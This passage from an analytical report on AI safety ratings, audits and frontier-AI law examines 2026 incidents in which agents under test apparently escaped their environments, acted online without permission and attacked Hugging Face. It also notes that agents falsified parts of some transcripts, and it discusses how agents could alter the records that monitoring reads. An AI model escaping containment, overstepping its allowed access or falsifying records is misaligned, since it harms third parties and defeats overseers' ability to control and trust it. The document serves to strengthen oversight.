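Sampling is a poor way to find something this rare. If a reviewer reads a random fraction f of the runs, the chance of missing all six is (1 − f)⁶. To bring that down to 5%, she would need

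f = 1 − 0.05^(1/6) = 0.39,

or about 55,000 runs.

Closing the connection would not have prevented every incident. In August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that an Anthropic model had taken unauthorised actions online during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it internet access.

### What the indicators covered

The table lists the conditions that combined at the two companies, next to the indicator in the Index whose published definition comes closest.

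| Condition | OpenAI | Anthropic | Closest indicator in the Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable model without its usual safeguards | Yes | Yes | Dangerous capability evaluations, which covers whether the company tests |
| Task the model could not complete as intended | 198 tasks never solved | Invented targets out of reach | None |
| Route to the internet | Shared internal service | Connection left open by mistake | None |
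| Monitoring | Did not cover these tests | Mostly samples, read afterwards | Internal monitoring and control |
| Outside contractor | None running the test | Irregular | External safety testing, which covers whether testers get meaningful access |
| Early warnings | Seen in May and June, not acted on | Nobody noticed until July | None for passing warnings to the right people |

The six definitions in the risk assessment domain cover which dangers a company tests for, how it brings out a model's full abilities, and whether outsiders take part. None covers whether the company runs its tests safely. Raters would be doing something similar if they gave a pathogen laboratory credit for its experiments on dangerous strains without asking about its airflow.

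The indicator for internal monitoring comes closest, but OpenAI could have truthfully reported that it monitored many of its training runs and most of its internal use of coding agents. A reviewer would have found the gap only by asking which activities OpenAI did not monitor.

The Index's reviewers noticed related weaknesses. They observed that OpenAI had finished its outside testing only after "some period of broad internal use", and advised it to assess the risks of internal use before that use began. One reviewer objected to relying on methods that detect misbehaviour, because "detection is not prevention". These comments were more useful than OpenAI's C+ for risk assessment, though none predicted an escape from a test.

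SaferAI's results also identified roughly the right weaknesses. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies scored near zero on looking for previously unknown risks, and that their precautions against loss of control were badly underdeveloped. But these findings applied to nearly the whole industry. The paper defines containment as preventing a model from being stolen or copying itself out, and a model can attack another company without either happening. SaferAI also scores published promises, so a developer could keep its score even if it left its monitoring off during a particular test.

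The cut-off date doesn't fully excuse the Index, because Anthropic's first incident and OpenAI's first warnings came before 3 June. But Anthropic did not yet know about its incident, and would honestly have answered "none" if the institute had asked about incidents. The institute would have learned more by asking about procedure, such as who confirms before each test that the environment is closed.

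Scoring each row of the table separately would still have missed the part of the danger that came from the conditions occurring together. An impossible task mostly wastes computing time if the agent can't get out, and a capable model without safeguards may be safe in a sealed environment. A better criterion would require a company to confirm both isolation and live monitoring before it removes a model's safeguards.

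### One tester for several companies

Irregular was also the outside tester in the Meta and Google cases. Ratings that assess one company at a time have no place to record that the companies share a tester, and they may give each company credit for using one. The arrangement is the same as Birch's three barriers and one contractor, except that here the barriers belong to competing companies.

Suppose a testing firm has a 2% chance each year of leaving a connection open by mistake. If three developers each use a different firm, the chance that all three are exposed in the same year is 0.02³, or 8 in a million. If they use the same firm and its mistake affects every client, the chance is 2%. The average number of exposed developers is 0.06 a year in both cases. Each developer's own rating could therefore be fair, but the ratings together would not show that sharing a firm makes the three more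 likely to fail at the same time. Sharing a firm also has an advantage, because one correction can protect every client.

Irregular's repeated involvement doesn't prove that the incidents had the same cause. Anthropic says that both it and Irregular could have checked the environment and the records more carefully, so the fault was not the contractor's alone. Irregular may appear often because it does a lot of this work. If it ran 80% of all such tests, three incidents at three companies would all involve it 51% of the time (0.8³), even if its tests were no riskier than anyone else's. An investigator would have to compare how the firm set up the tests for each client to determine whether the incidents shared a cause.

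The Future of Life Institute could find such overlaps with little extra work. It already surveys companies about their financial and governance ties to each outside tester, so it could sort the answers by tester as well as by company. It would then know which testers to question about their own precautions.

### Whether the incidents are a fair test

Raters can reasonably defend OpenAI's risk assessment grade by saying that they never set out to predict break-ins. That domain grades how thoroughly a company tests its models, and OpenAI's testing was broad. But the institute presents the Index as a measure of how responsibly companies develop advanced AI, which includes running dangerous tests safely.

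There are also very few incidents to learn from. The four companies that disclosed them are the top four of the nine in the Index. If disclosure were unrelated to grades, the chance of getting exactly those four would be 1 in 126. The top companies probably test more, and the Index gives them better grades for sharing information, so the pattern doesn't show that good safety practices cause break-ins. The Decoder reports that METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies.

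Lowering a grade for every disclosed incident would reward companies that don't look for incidents. Suppose another developer also had six bad runs but reviewed only a random 5% of its records. It would have a 74% chance (0.95⁶) of finding none of them, and would then appear safer than Anthropic. Wijk and colleagues similarly worried that their report might discourage companies from inviting investigators. They admit that this affected some of their drafting, but they stand by their conclusions.

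A fairer rating would grade how quickly a company finds an incident and how much of its testing it reviews. In a letter to Anthropic, US Rep. Casar's office noted that the earliest incident went unnoticed for about three months, and that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught it. OpenAI took nine days to connect its agents to the break-in, but a rater who looked only at that figure would miss that about eight weeks had passed since its staff first saw agents online without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) makes the same criticism.

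### What changed afterwards

The Index can cover these incidents without new criteria, because the summer edition added an indicator for major safety incidents and companies' responses to them. However, the indicator's definition refers to a company's "AI products", and the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. Someone applying the definition literally might leave out much of the incident, though a reviewer with discretion would probably count it.

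The effect on the overall grade would be small. The indicator is one of nine in the current harms domain, where OpenAI has a C. Even if every reviewer lowered that C to an F, OpenAI's overall score would fall by 0.33 (2.0 / 6) to 1.95, a C- that would put it just behind Google DeepMind.

Anthropic has raised its estimate of the risk that a misaligned model, one that acts against its developer's intentions, causes a catastrophe. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the estimate went from "very low" in February to "low" in August. But this is a self-rating, and the August report covers the period to 15 July, eight days before Anthropic started its review, so the change was not clearly a response to the incidents.

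The developers' procedures have changed more clearly. In a later assessment, Anthropic says its pre-release checks "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has added tests that include a faulty task with no permitted solution. It has also asked outside testers who work with less-protected models to confirm that the environment is closed, check that each task can be solved, tell the model what is off limits, and monitor it live. A rater could turn these four practices into checklist items almost unchanged. Checking that each task can be solved would be hard, though, because the designers of OpenAI's test could not always tell which tasks were impossible.

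OpenAI has replaced some discretion with a rule. Staff who receive one of the most severe alerts are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. In June, the staff on call used their own judgment when they advised that the test could continue. A rater with access to the company's records could check how often staff meet the 30-minute limit, but the records would have to be kept where agents cannot alter them. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated.

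## How AI law and audits divide rules from judgment

OpenAI set its own 30-minute limit and can change it without asking anyone. The same used to be true of almost every promise in a developer's safety framework, but the European Union and three American states have now made some of these promises legally binding. Each had to decide how much to specify in rules beforehand and whose judgment to rely on for the rest.

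### Principles first, rules later

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) argues that governments should start with broad standards, or principles. A law might require developers only to reduce risks to an acceptable level. Regulators and independent third parties would closely monitor how each company complied, while governments urgently built up their own expertise. As good practice became clearer, more requirements would become rules.

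They make this choice separately for each requirement, using two sets of questions. The first set, which limits how specific a requirement should be, covers whether anyone understands the risk, whether a known precaution reduces it, how much companies need certainty, and how far their interests match the public's. The second set helps decide whether legislators, regulators or standards bodies should fill in the details, which depends partly on who has the expertise and who can revise the text quickly.

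Tests for dangerous capabilities are better suited to fairly broad standards than to detailed rules. The results depend heavily on how well testers draw out what a model can do, and the techniques for this change quickly, so a law that prescribed one test would soon be out of date. But a law can already list the kinds of information that developers must report about their models. Kaplow's break-even calculation would support the same division, because a list of reporting categories stays useful for longer than a prescribed test.

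Schuett and colleagues state seven assumptions behind their advice and accept that a more rule-based approach might be better if any is wrong. They assume that the risks are poorly understood, that safety practices are immature, and that developers are best placed to improve those practices. They also assume that developers' interests differ from the public's, that regulators know less than developers, that regulators can judge a developer's practices better than they can write detailed rules, and that developers can cope with legal uncertainty.

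The assumption about regulators' judgment is the most doubtful. To judge whether a test environment is adequately contained, an official has to imagine how agents might get out of it, and OpenAI's own staff failed to do this in 2026. A rule requiring someone to first confirm that the environment is closed would have been much easier to apply. But few people would have thought to write that rule before the incidents, which supports the advice to start with broad requirements.

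Schuett and colleagues admit that they don't know whether principles or rules work better when companies' interests differ from the public's. A company can interpret a principle in its own favour, or follow the wording of a rule while defeating its purpose. They propose close oversight to address both problems, so their proposal depends on governments hiring enough capable people. If a government adopts the principles but delays the hiring, it leaves companies to regulate themselves.

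Finance gives some reason to worry about principles-based AI regulation. *A Four-Axis Trustworthiness Benchmark for LLM-as-Judge in Principle-Based Regulation* (2026) notes that principles-based financial regulation retreated after the banking crisis, and financial regulators had far more experience of their industry than AI regulators have. Nuclear power is also an awkward precedent. American reactor regulation started with specific rules and moved towards principles from the 1990s. But as Schuett and colleagues point out, its first regulators knew more than the industry because the technology came from the military.

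### What each law fixes

The laws use numerical thresholds to define whom they cover. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The American state laws set the threshold at 10²⁶ and reserve their heaviest duties for developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. Schuett and colleagues call computing power a proxy for a model's capabilities, which are themselves only a proxy for risk. Only a handful of models exceed 10²⁶ operations today, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

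A developer can show that it complies with the EU's AI Act by signing the Code of Practice and giving the AI Office a framework that meets the Code's criteria, according to Stelling and colleagues. The Code's chapter on safety and security requires every signatory to assess four risks: mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents. The developer divides each risk into levels, defines them in measurable terms and explains which levels it will accept. Officials then judge whether the explanation is good enough.

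Meta refused to sign the Code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies more on publication. Like the New York and Illinois laws, it requires developers to publish a framework and comply with it, publish transparency reports, and send state officials their assessments of catastrophic risk and reports of critical safety incidents (DLA Piper, 2026). SB 53 specifies the subjects a framework must cover, such as dangerous capabilities and model security, but lets the developer decide what counts as too dangerous and what to do about it.

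The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 banned the release of a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This broad standard applied to the model itself, and officials and courts would have had to decide what was unreasonable. The governor negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's. The final law, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California, and creates a state office to oversee them. New York kept the duties that are easy to check but dropped the one that dealt most directly with whether a model was safe to release.

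Illinois's SB 315 adds a requirement that large developers hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The governor signed the bill on 6 July 2026, and most of it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes detailed rules on the auditor's competence and conflicts of interest, and on publication of the report. The law also requires an anonymous channel for employees' concerns, with monthly updates to the employee and quarterly summaries to the company's directors.

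Law firms already describe the scope of the audit differently. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says it covers all the developer's obligations under the law and its internal controls for meeting them. Wilson Sonsini mentions only the requirements on frameworks. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes a shift from asking companies to document their processes to asking them to show that the processes work as intended.

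A process can work as intended and still be too weak. Suppose a company promises in its safety framework that staff will read 5% of test records each month. An auditor who finds that they did should report that the company complied. But if only a handful of runs were dangerous, a sample that small would probably miss them. The auditor could report this weakness only if the law or her contract let her judge whether the promise was adequate, as well as whether the company kept it.

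As first drafted, California's SB 813 (2025) would have let the state approve private bodies to certify developers that volunteered, and would have given certified developers some protection from lawsuits. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues for a similar exchange. It opposes using lawsuits to make developers pay for the harm their services cause, but accepts that any sound system must make them bear at least some of the cost. Private bodies could revise their criteria faster than a legislature could, but if several competed for the same few developers, the most lenient might attract the most clients.

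AB 1405 would have required auditors to register with the state and meet standards of independence, and it would have let the public report misconduct. This would have helped a developer's customers check an auditor's record, but it would not have required any developer to hire an auditor. When Davis Wright Tremaine compared the three state laws in July 2026, neither California nor New York required an independent audit.

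| Instrument | Fixed in advance | Left to the developer | Left to an official or auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Four risks to assess, reporting deadlines | Levels of risk and which to accept | Whether the framework is adequate |
| SB 53 (California) | Subjects to cover, reporting deadlines, maximum fine | Thresholds, safeguards and wording | What counts as a violation |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Similar, with faster reporting | Similar | Similar, with a new office for oversight |
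| SB 315 (Illinois) | Similar, plus a yearly audit | Similar, plus which auditor to hire | Whether the developer complied |
| SB 813 (first draft) | How private bodies gain approval | Whether to seek certification | The criteria and the certificate |
| AB 1405 (as drafted) | Registration and conduct of auditors | Whether to have an audit | The findings |
| White House Accord | Four layers of oversight | How each layer works | How to test the safeguards |

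Most of these instruments specify what a company must write about and how quickly it must report, but let the company decide how much risk is acceptable. Only the EU's gives an official a clear role in questioning that decision.

### Fines for broken promises

SB 53 allows a fine of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own framework. Stelling and colleagues point out that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. A company that promised to pause but carried on training can be fined, while one that did the same after writing only that it "may consider" pausing can avoid a fine.

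The fines themselves are probably too small to have much effect. Suppose a company makes ten specific promises, has a 10% chance of breaking each one in a year, and is fined for half of the breaches. Its expected fines are

10 × 0.10 × 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $500,000,

or at most 0.1% of revenue for a developer large enough to have the heaviest duties. That would hardly persuade a company to rewrite its framework. It also wouldn't persuade one to keep a promise to pause if the pause would cost $100 million. But an investigation also brings lawyers, bad publicity and demands for documents, and a company can avoid much of this too by promising less.

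In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that OpenAI treated as highly capable at hacking. The group said that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misalignment for such a model. OpenAI replied that it had complied. It said that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods. Clearer wording would have better protected either the public or OpenAI, depending on whether it required the safeguards in this case.

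Three months later OpenAI separated its legal commitments from its wider policy. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the requirements of California and the EU. OpenAI (2026) says the older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and includes internal practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic had published a separate compliance framework in December 2025. Separation makes it easier for a company to put ambitious promises in a document where breaking them is less likely to lead to a fine. This doesn't prove that either company wanted to escape fines, since regulators may find a document written for them easier to use.

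OpenAI's legal document applies to models it has released and "in some cases" to models it uses internally, for risks that arise when a model evades oversight. Officials would have to decide whether the document covers a test of a research prototype, such as the one behind the Hugging Face attack, before they could assess whether OpenAI had followed it.

Some parts of the laws discourage vagueness. A framework has to address every required subject, and SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Stelling and colleagues found that outsiders often can't tell whether a company changed its framework for a good reason or weakened it. According to Skadden, the Illinois law requires a developer to publish any material change to its framework within 30 days and justify it.

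A legislature could also remove much of the advantage of vague wording by making a few promises compulsory. For example, it could require every large developer to name the person who can stop a training run and to confirm isolation before a dangerous test. No company would then take on extra legal risk by making these promises.

Each state's attorney general will largely decide how strict the laws are in practice. Wilson Sonsini notes that only the attorney general can enforce the Illinois law, and that members of the public can't sue under it. New York also bars such suits, and in California only the attorney general can seek fines. An attorney general who treats "may consider" as a promise to hold a meeting and record the decision would give the phrase some force.

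### The White House Accord

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a voluntary agreement on 29 September 2026. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the agreement has four layers: each company monitors its models during training and use, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an independent outsider checks it again, and a board committee receives the reports and makes sure problems get fixed.

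The internal team and the board committee would fill gaps in developers' frameworks. Stelling and colleagues had given seven of 12 developers 0% for the role of internal audit, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also 0%. The Accord also calls for companies to prevent their models from hacking into systems in unintended ways, a failure that several of the companies had just disclosed.

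The Accord specifies who should check but gives little detail on how. It appoints no common auditor and sets no single testing method, though the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. One auditor might spend a week reading a company's reports and another three months trying to break out of its test environment, and both could conclude that the controls work. Each company can also choose its own auditor, an arrangement that produced false readings in Gujarat.

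### Arguing that a system is safe

A safety case can use both fixed criteria and judgment. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The operator has to make the argument and support each step with evidence, and an assessor then looks for the weakest step.

At Birch, the laboratory whose three barriers had one contractor, the operator's main claim would be that microbes cannot escape. It would argue that a microbe has to pass three barriers and that they are unlikely to fail together. The inspection records support the first point, but the second needs separate evidence. An assessor who asked for that evidence would soon learn about the contractor. A checklist that scored each barrier separately would not have required anyone to claim that the barriers were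 independent.

According to Stelling and colleagues, a developer can argue that an AI model is unable to do serious harm, that safeguards would stop it, or that it is unlikely to try. As models become more capable, the first argument gets harder to make, and developers have to rely more on the other two.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer argues from safeguards. Its test environment fails in 1% of training runs, and its monitoring misses 10% of escapes. If these failures are independent, the chance of an unnoticed escape is

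0.01 × 0.10 = 0.001,

or 1 in 1,000 runs. The assessor asks whether an agent that gets out could also alter the records that the monitoring software reads. If it could, and the monitoring would then miss 60% of escapes, the chance is 6 in 1,000. Neither safeguard has become worse by its own test, but the argument that joined them was wrong.

A regulator can set the main claim and the greatest acceptable risk, require a table of shared causes, and forbid any run from starting without an accepted safety case. The operator still chooses the argument, and the assessor judges whether it holds. This method is also stricter than a weighted sum, because good evidence for one step can't make up for a missing step elsewhere.

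*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough. It leaves open whether a safety case or a set of specific rules is easier to game, and suggests that rules could follow once people know more. A company can game a safety case by leaving out awkward evidence, or game a list of rules by doing the minimum for each item. The safety case is harder to game only if the assessor knows enough to notice the missing evidence.

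In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour appears at each level of capability.

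The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarises the first guidelines, which cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. A developer should avoid rewarding a model for cheating, attack its own test environment to find gaps, keep agents' records where nobody can change them, and use alerts that automatically pause a run. Many of these are checklist items. They become a safety case only when the developer explains why they are enough together, for example by showing that the alerts would still work after an agent had escaped.

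The guidelines cover a model's training but not its later use. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved to the next stage. The bodies it names to review and oversee these decisions belong to OpenAI or its foundation. These bodies may ask hard questions, but outsiders can't yet see the safety cases or the answers.

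Britain has already seen a safety case fail. In September 2006 an RAF Nimrod, a patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave concluded that fuel had probably reached a hot air duct. Three design changes, made over about 20 years, had together created the danger.

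The aircraft's recent safety case should have identified this. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, had prepared it for the Ministry of Defence between 2001 and 2005. Haddon-Cave found that the people involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the work as paperwork. When BAE presented the work as complete, it had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, gave its support without checking the work properly.

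The Nimrod safety case failed much as Power's theory of auditing predicts. Everyone could point to a large document, but nobody used it to look for a reason to ground the aircraft. Haddon-Cave wanted shorter cases that the equipment's operators could understand and use. A fixed rule would also have helped, because counting open hazards requires no judgment. If the ministry had refused to accept a case with any serious hazard still open or unclassified, BAE could not have passed this one off as finished.

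An AI developer may assume that a training run is safe because the last 50 caused no harm, much as an operator might assume that an aircraft is safe because it has flown for 30 years. The assessor therefore needs to gain from finding a fault, or at least lose nothing. She also needs the authority to reopen the case when the model, the tools or the test environment changes.

By 1 December 2026 OpenAI had proposed a broader version of the same approach. Developers would agree on limits to how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, and a company would have to prove that its safeguards were adequate before its models passed a limit. Each limit would be a rule for when a company must make its case. The criteria for the first limit would focus on whether people can still monitor the model. OpenAI left open who would enforce the limits. It published the proposal hours after Anthropic's chief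 executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation on the pace of development.

It is difficult to set a number for the limit. OpenAI suggests starting with perplexity (a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text) together with other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't check OpenAI's published values. A limit based on perplexity alone could therefore let a much more capable model through without a safety case.

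### How much an audit can establish

The word "audit" can mean anything from reading a company's policy to searching its computers. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Miles Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels so that readers know how far to trust an audit. The lowest covers audits with limited time and access, like much of the outside testing companies already arrange. The highest requires continuous checks that could detect deliberate deception, and is meant to be strong enough to support international agreements.

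The levels fix how closely the auditor looks, but she still has to judge what she finds. This division is useful because a buyer or regulator could require a certain level without writing the tests. The levels would also make the Illinois audits and those under the White House Accord easier to compare. But the level of an audit doesn't indicate its result, since a company can fail a thorough audit or pass a superficial one.

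The OpenAI incident shows why the length of an audit matters. About 45 days passed between late May, when staff first saw agents online without permission, and the attack on Hugging Face. If an auditor spent two weeks a year at OpenAI, starting on a random day, the chance that her visit would overlap with those 45 days is

(45 + 14) / 365 = 0.16.

An auditor who visited later could still find the warnings in the records, but only after the attack. Even an auditor who arrived in time would have needed access to internal alerts, since she could not have learned about them from the published framework.

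An auditor with enough access to copy a model or read its security plans becomes another target for thieves, so companies have a legitimate reason to limit what she can take away. They can let her work on company computers under supervision, but then she partly depends on the company to show her the right systems, which is a weakness if the audit is supposed to detect deception.

### Evaluators who stay

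Embedded evaluators would work inside a company all year. Schuett and colleagues suggested in 2024 that some regulators might work permanently in developers' offices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei called for embedded evaluators from outside organisations and committed Anthropic to accepting them. ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match the commitment.

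An evaluator who is on site every day can ask about an alert while there is still time to stop a test. She can also learn which staff know about which problems, and so connect warnings that different teams have kept to themselves. The company would find it harder to prepare for her than for a yearly visit.

The resident inspectors at Davis-Besse saw the signs of corrosion but didn't understand them, so being on site is not enough. An embedded evaluator therefore needs a way to send odd findings to specialists outside the company, even when she can't explain why they matter. She also needs a fixed right to have her concerns answered, because if the company can ignore her, her presence may only make its decisions look better supervised than they are.

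Money is probably not the main obstacle. Suppose each of nine developers has four evaluators, and the organisation that employs the evaluators needs another nine people to cover training and absences. At $500,000 each, these 45 people would cost $22.5 million a year, or $2.5 million per developer. That is 0.5% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million a year, and a much smaller share for the largest companies. Smaller developers would find it harder to pay, which is a reason to base fees on revenue.

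Independence is harder to secure, because evaluators who spend years in the same company's office are more likely to be captured by it. A central fund could pay the evaluators and assign them to companies, as in the Gujarat trial, and they could move to another company every two years. Banning them from working for a developer soon after evaluating it would also help, but might discourage good candidates from applying. Companies will also worry that evaluators who move between competitors could reveal their secrets.

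The biggest obstacle is the shortage of qualified reviewers. Suppose a safety case takes five reviewers six weeks. Reviewing one for each of the 30 models expected to exceed the American threshold by 2027 would take 900 person-weeks, or a year for 20 people who each work 45 weeks. Reviewing 200 cases would take the same people almost seven years. AI models cannot yet safely replace them, since *A Four-Axis Trustworthiness Benchmark for LLM-as-Judge in Principle-Based Regulation* found AI judges poorly calibrated and open to gaming in regulatory settings.

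Fixed rules can reduce how much of this expertise audits need. People with ordinary audit training could check whether a company reported on time, named someone who can stop a run and closed every serious hazard in its safety case. The few specialists could then spend their time on the arguments that connect the safeguards. But they should not all work in one team, because a team that reviews every developer could make the same mistake about all of them.
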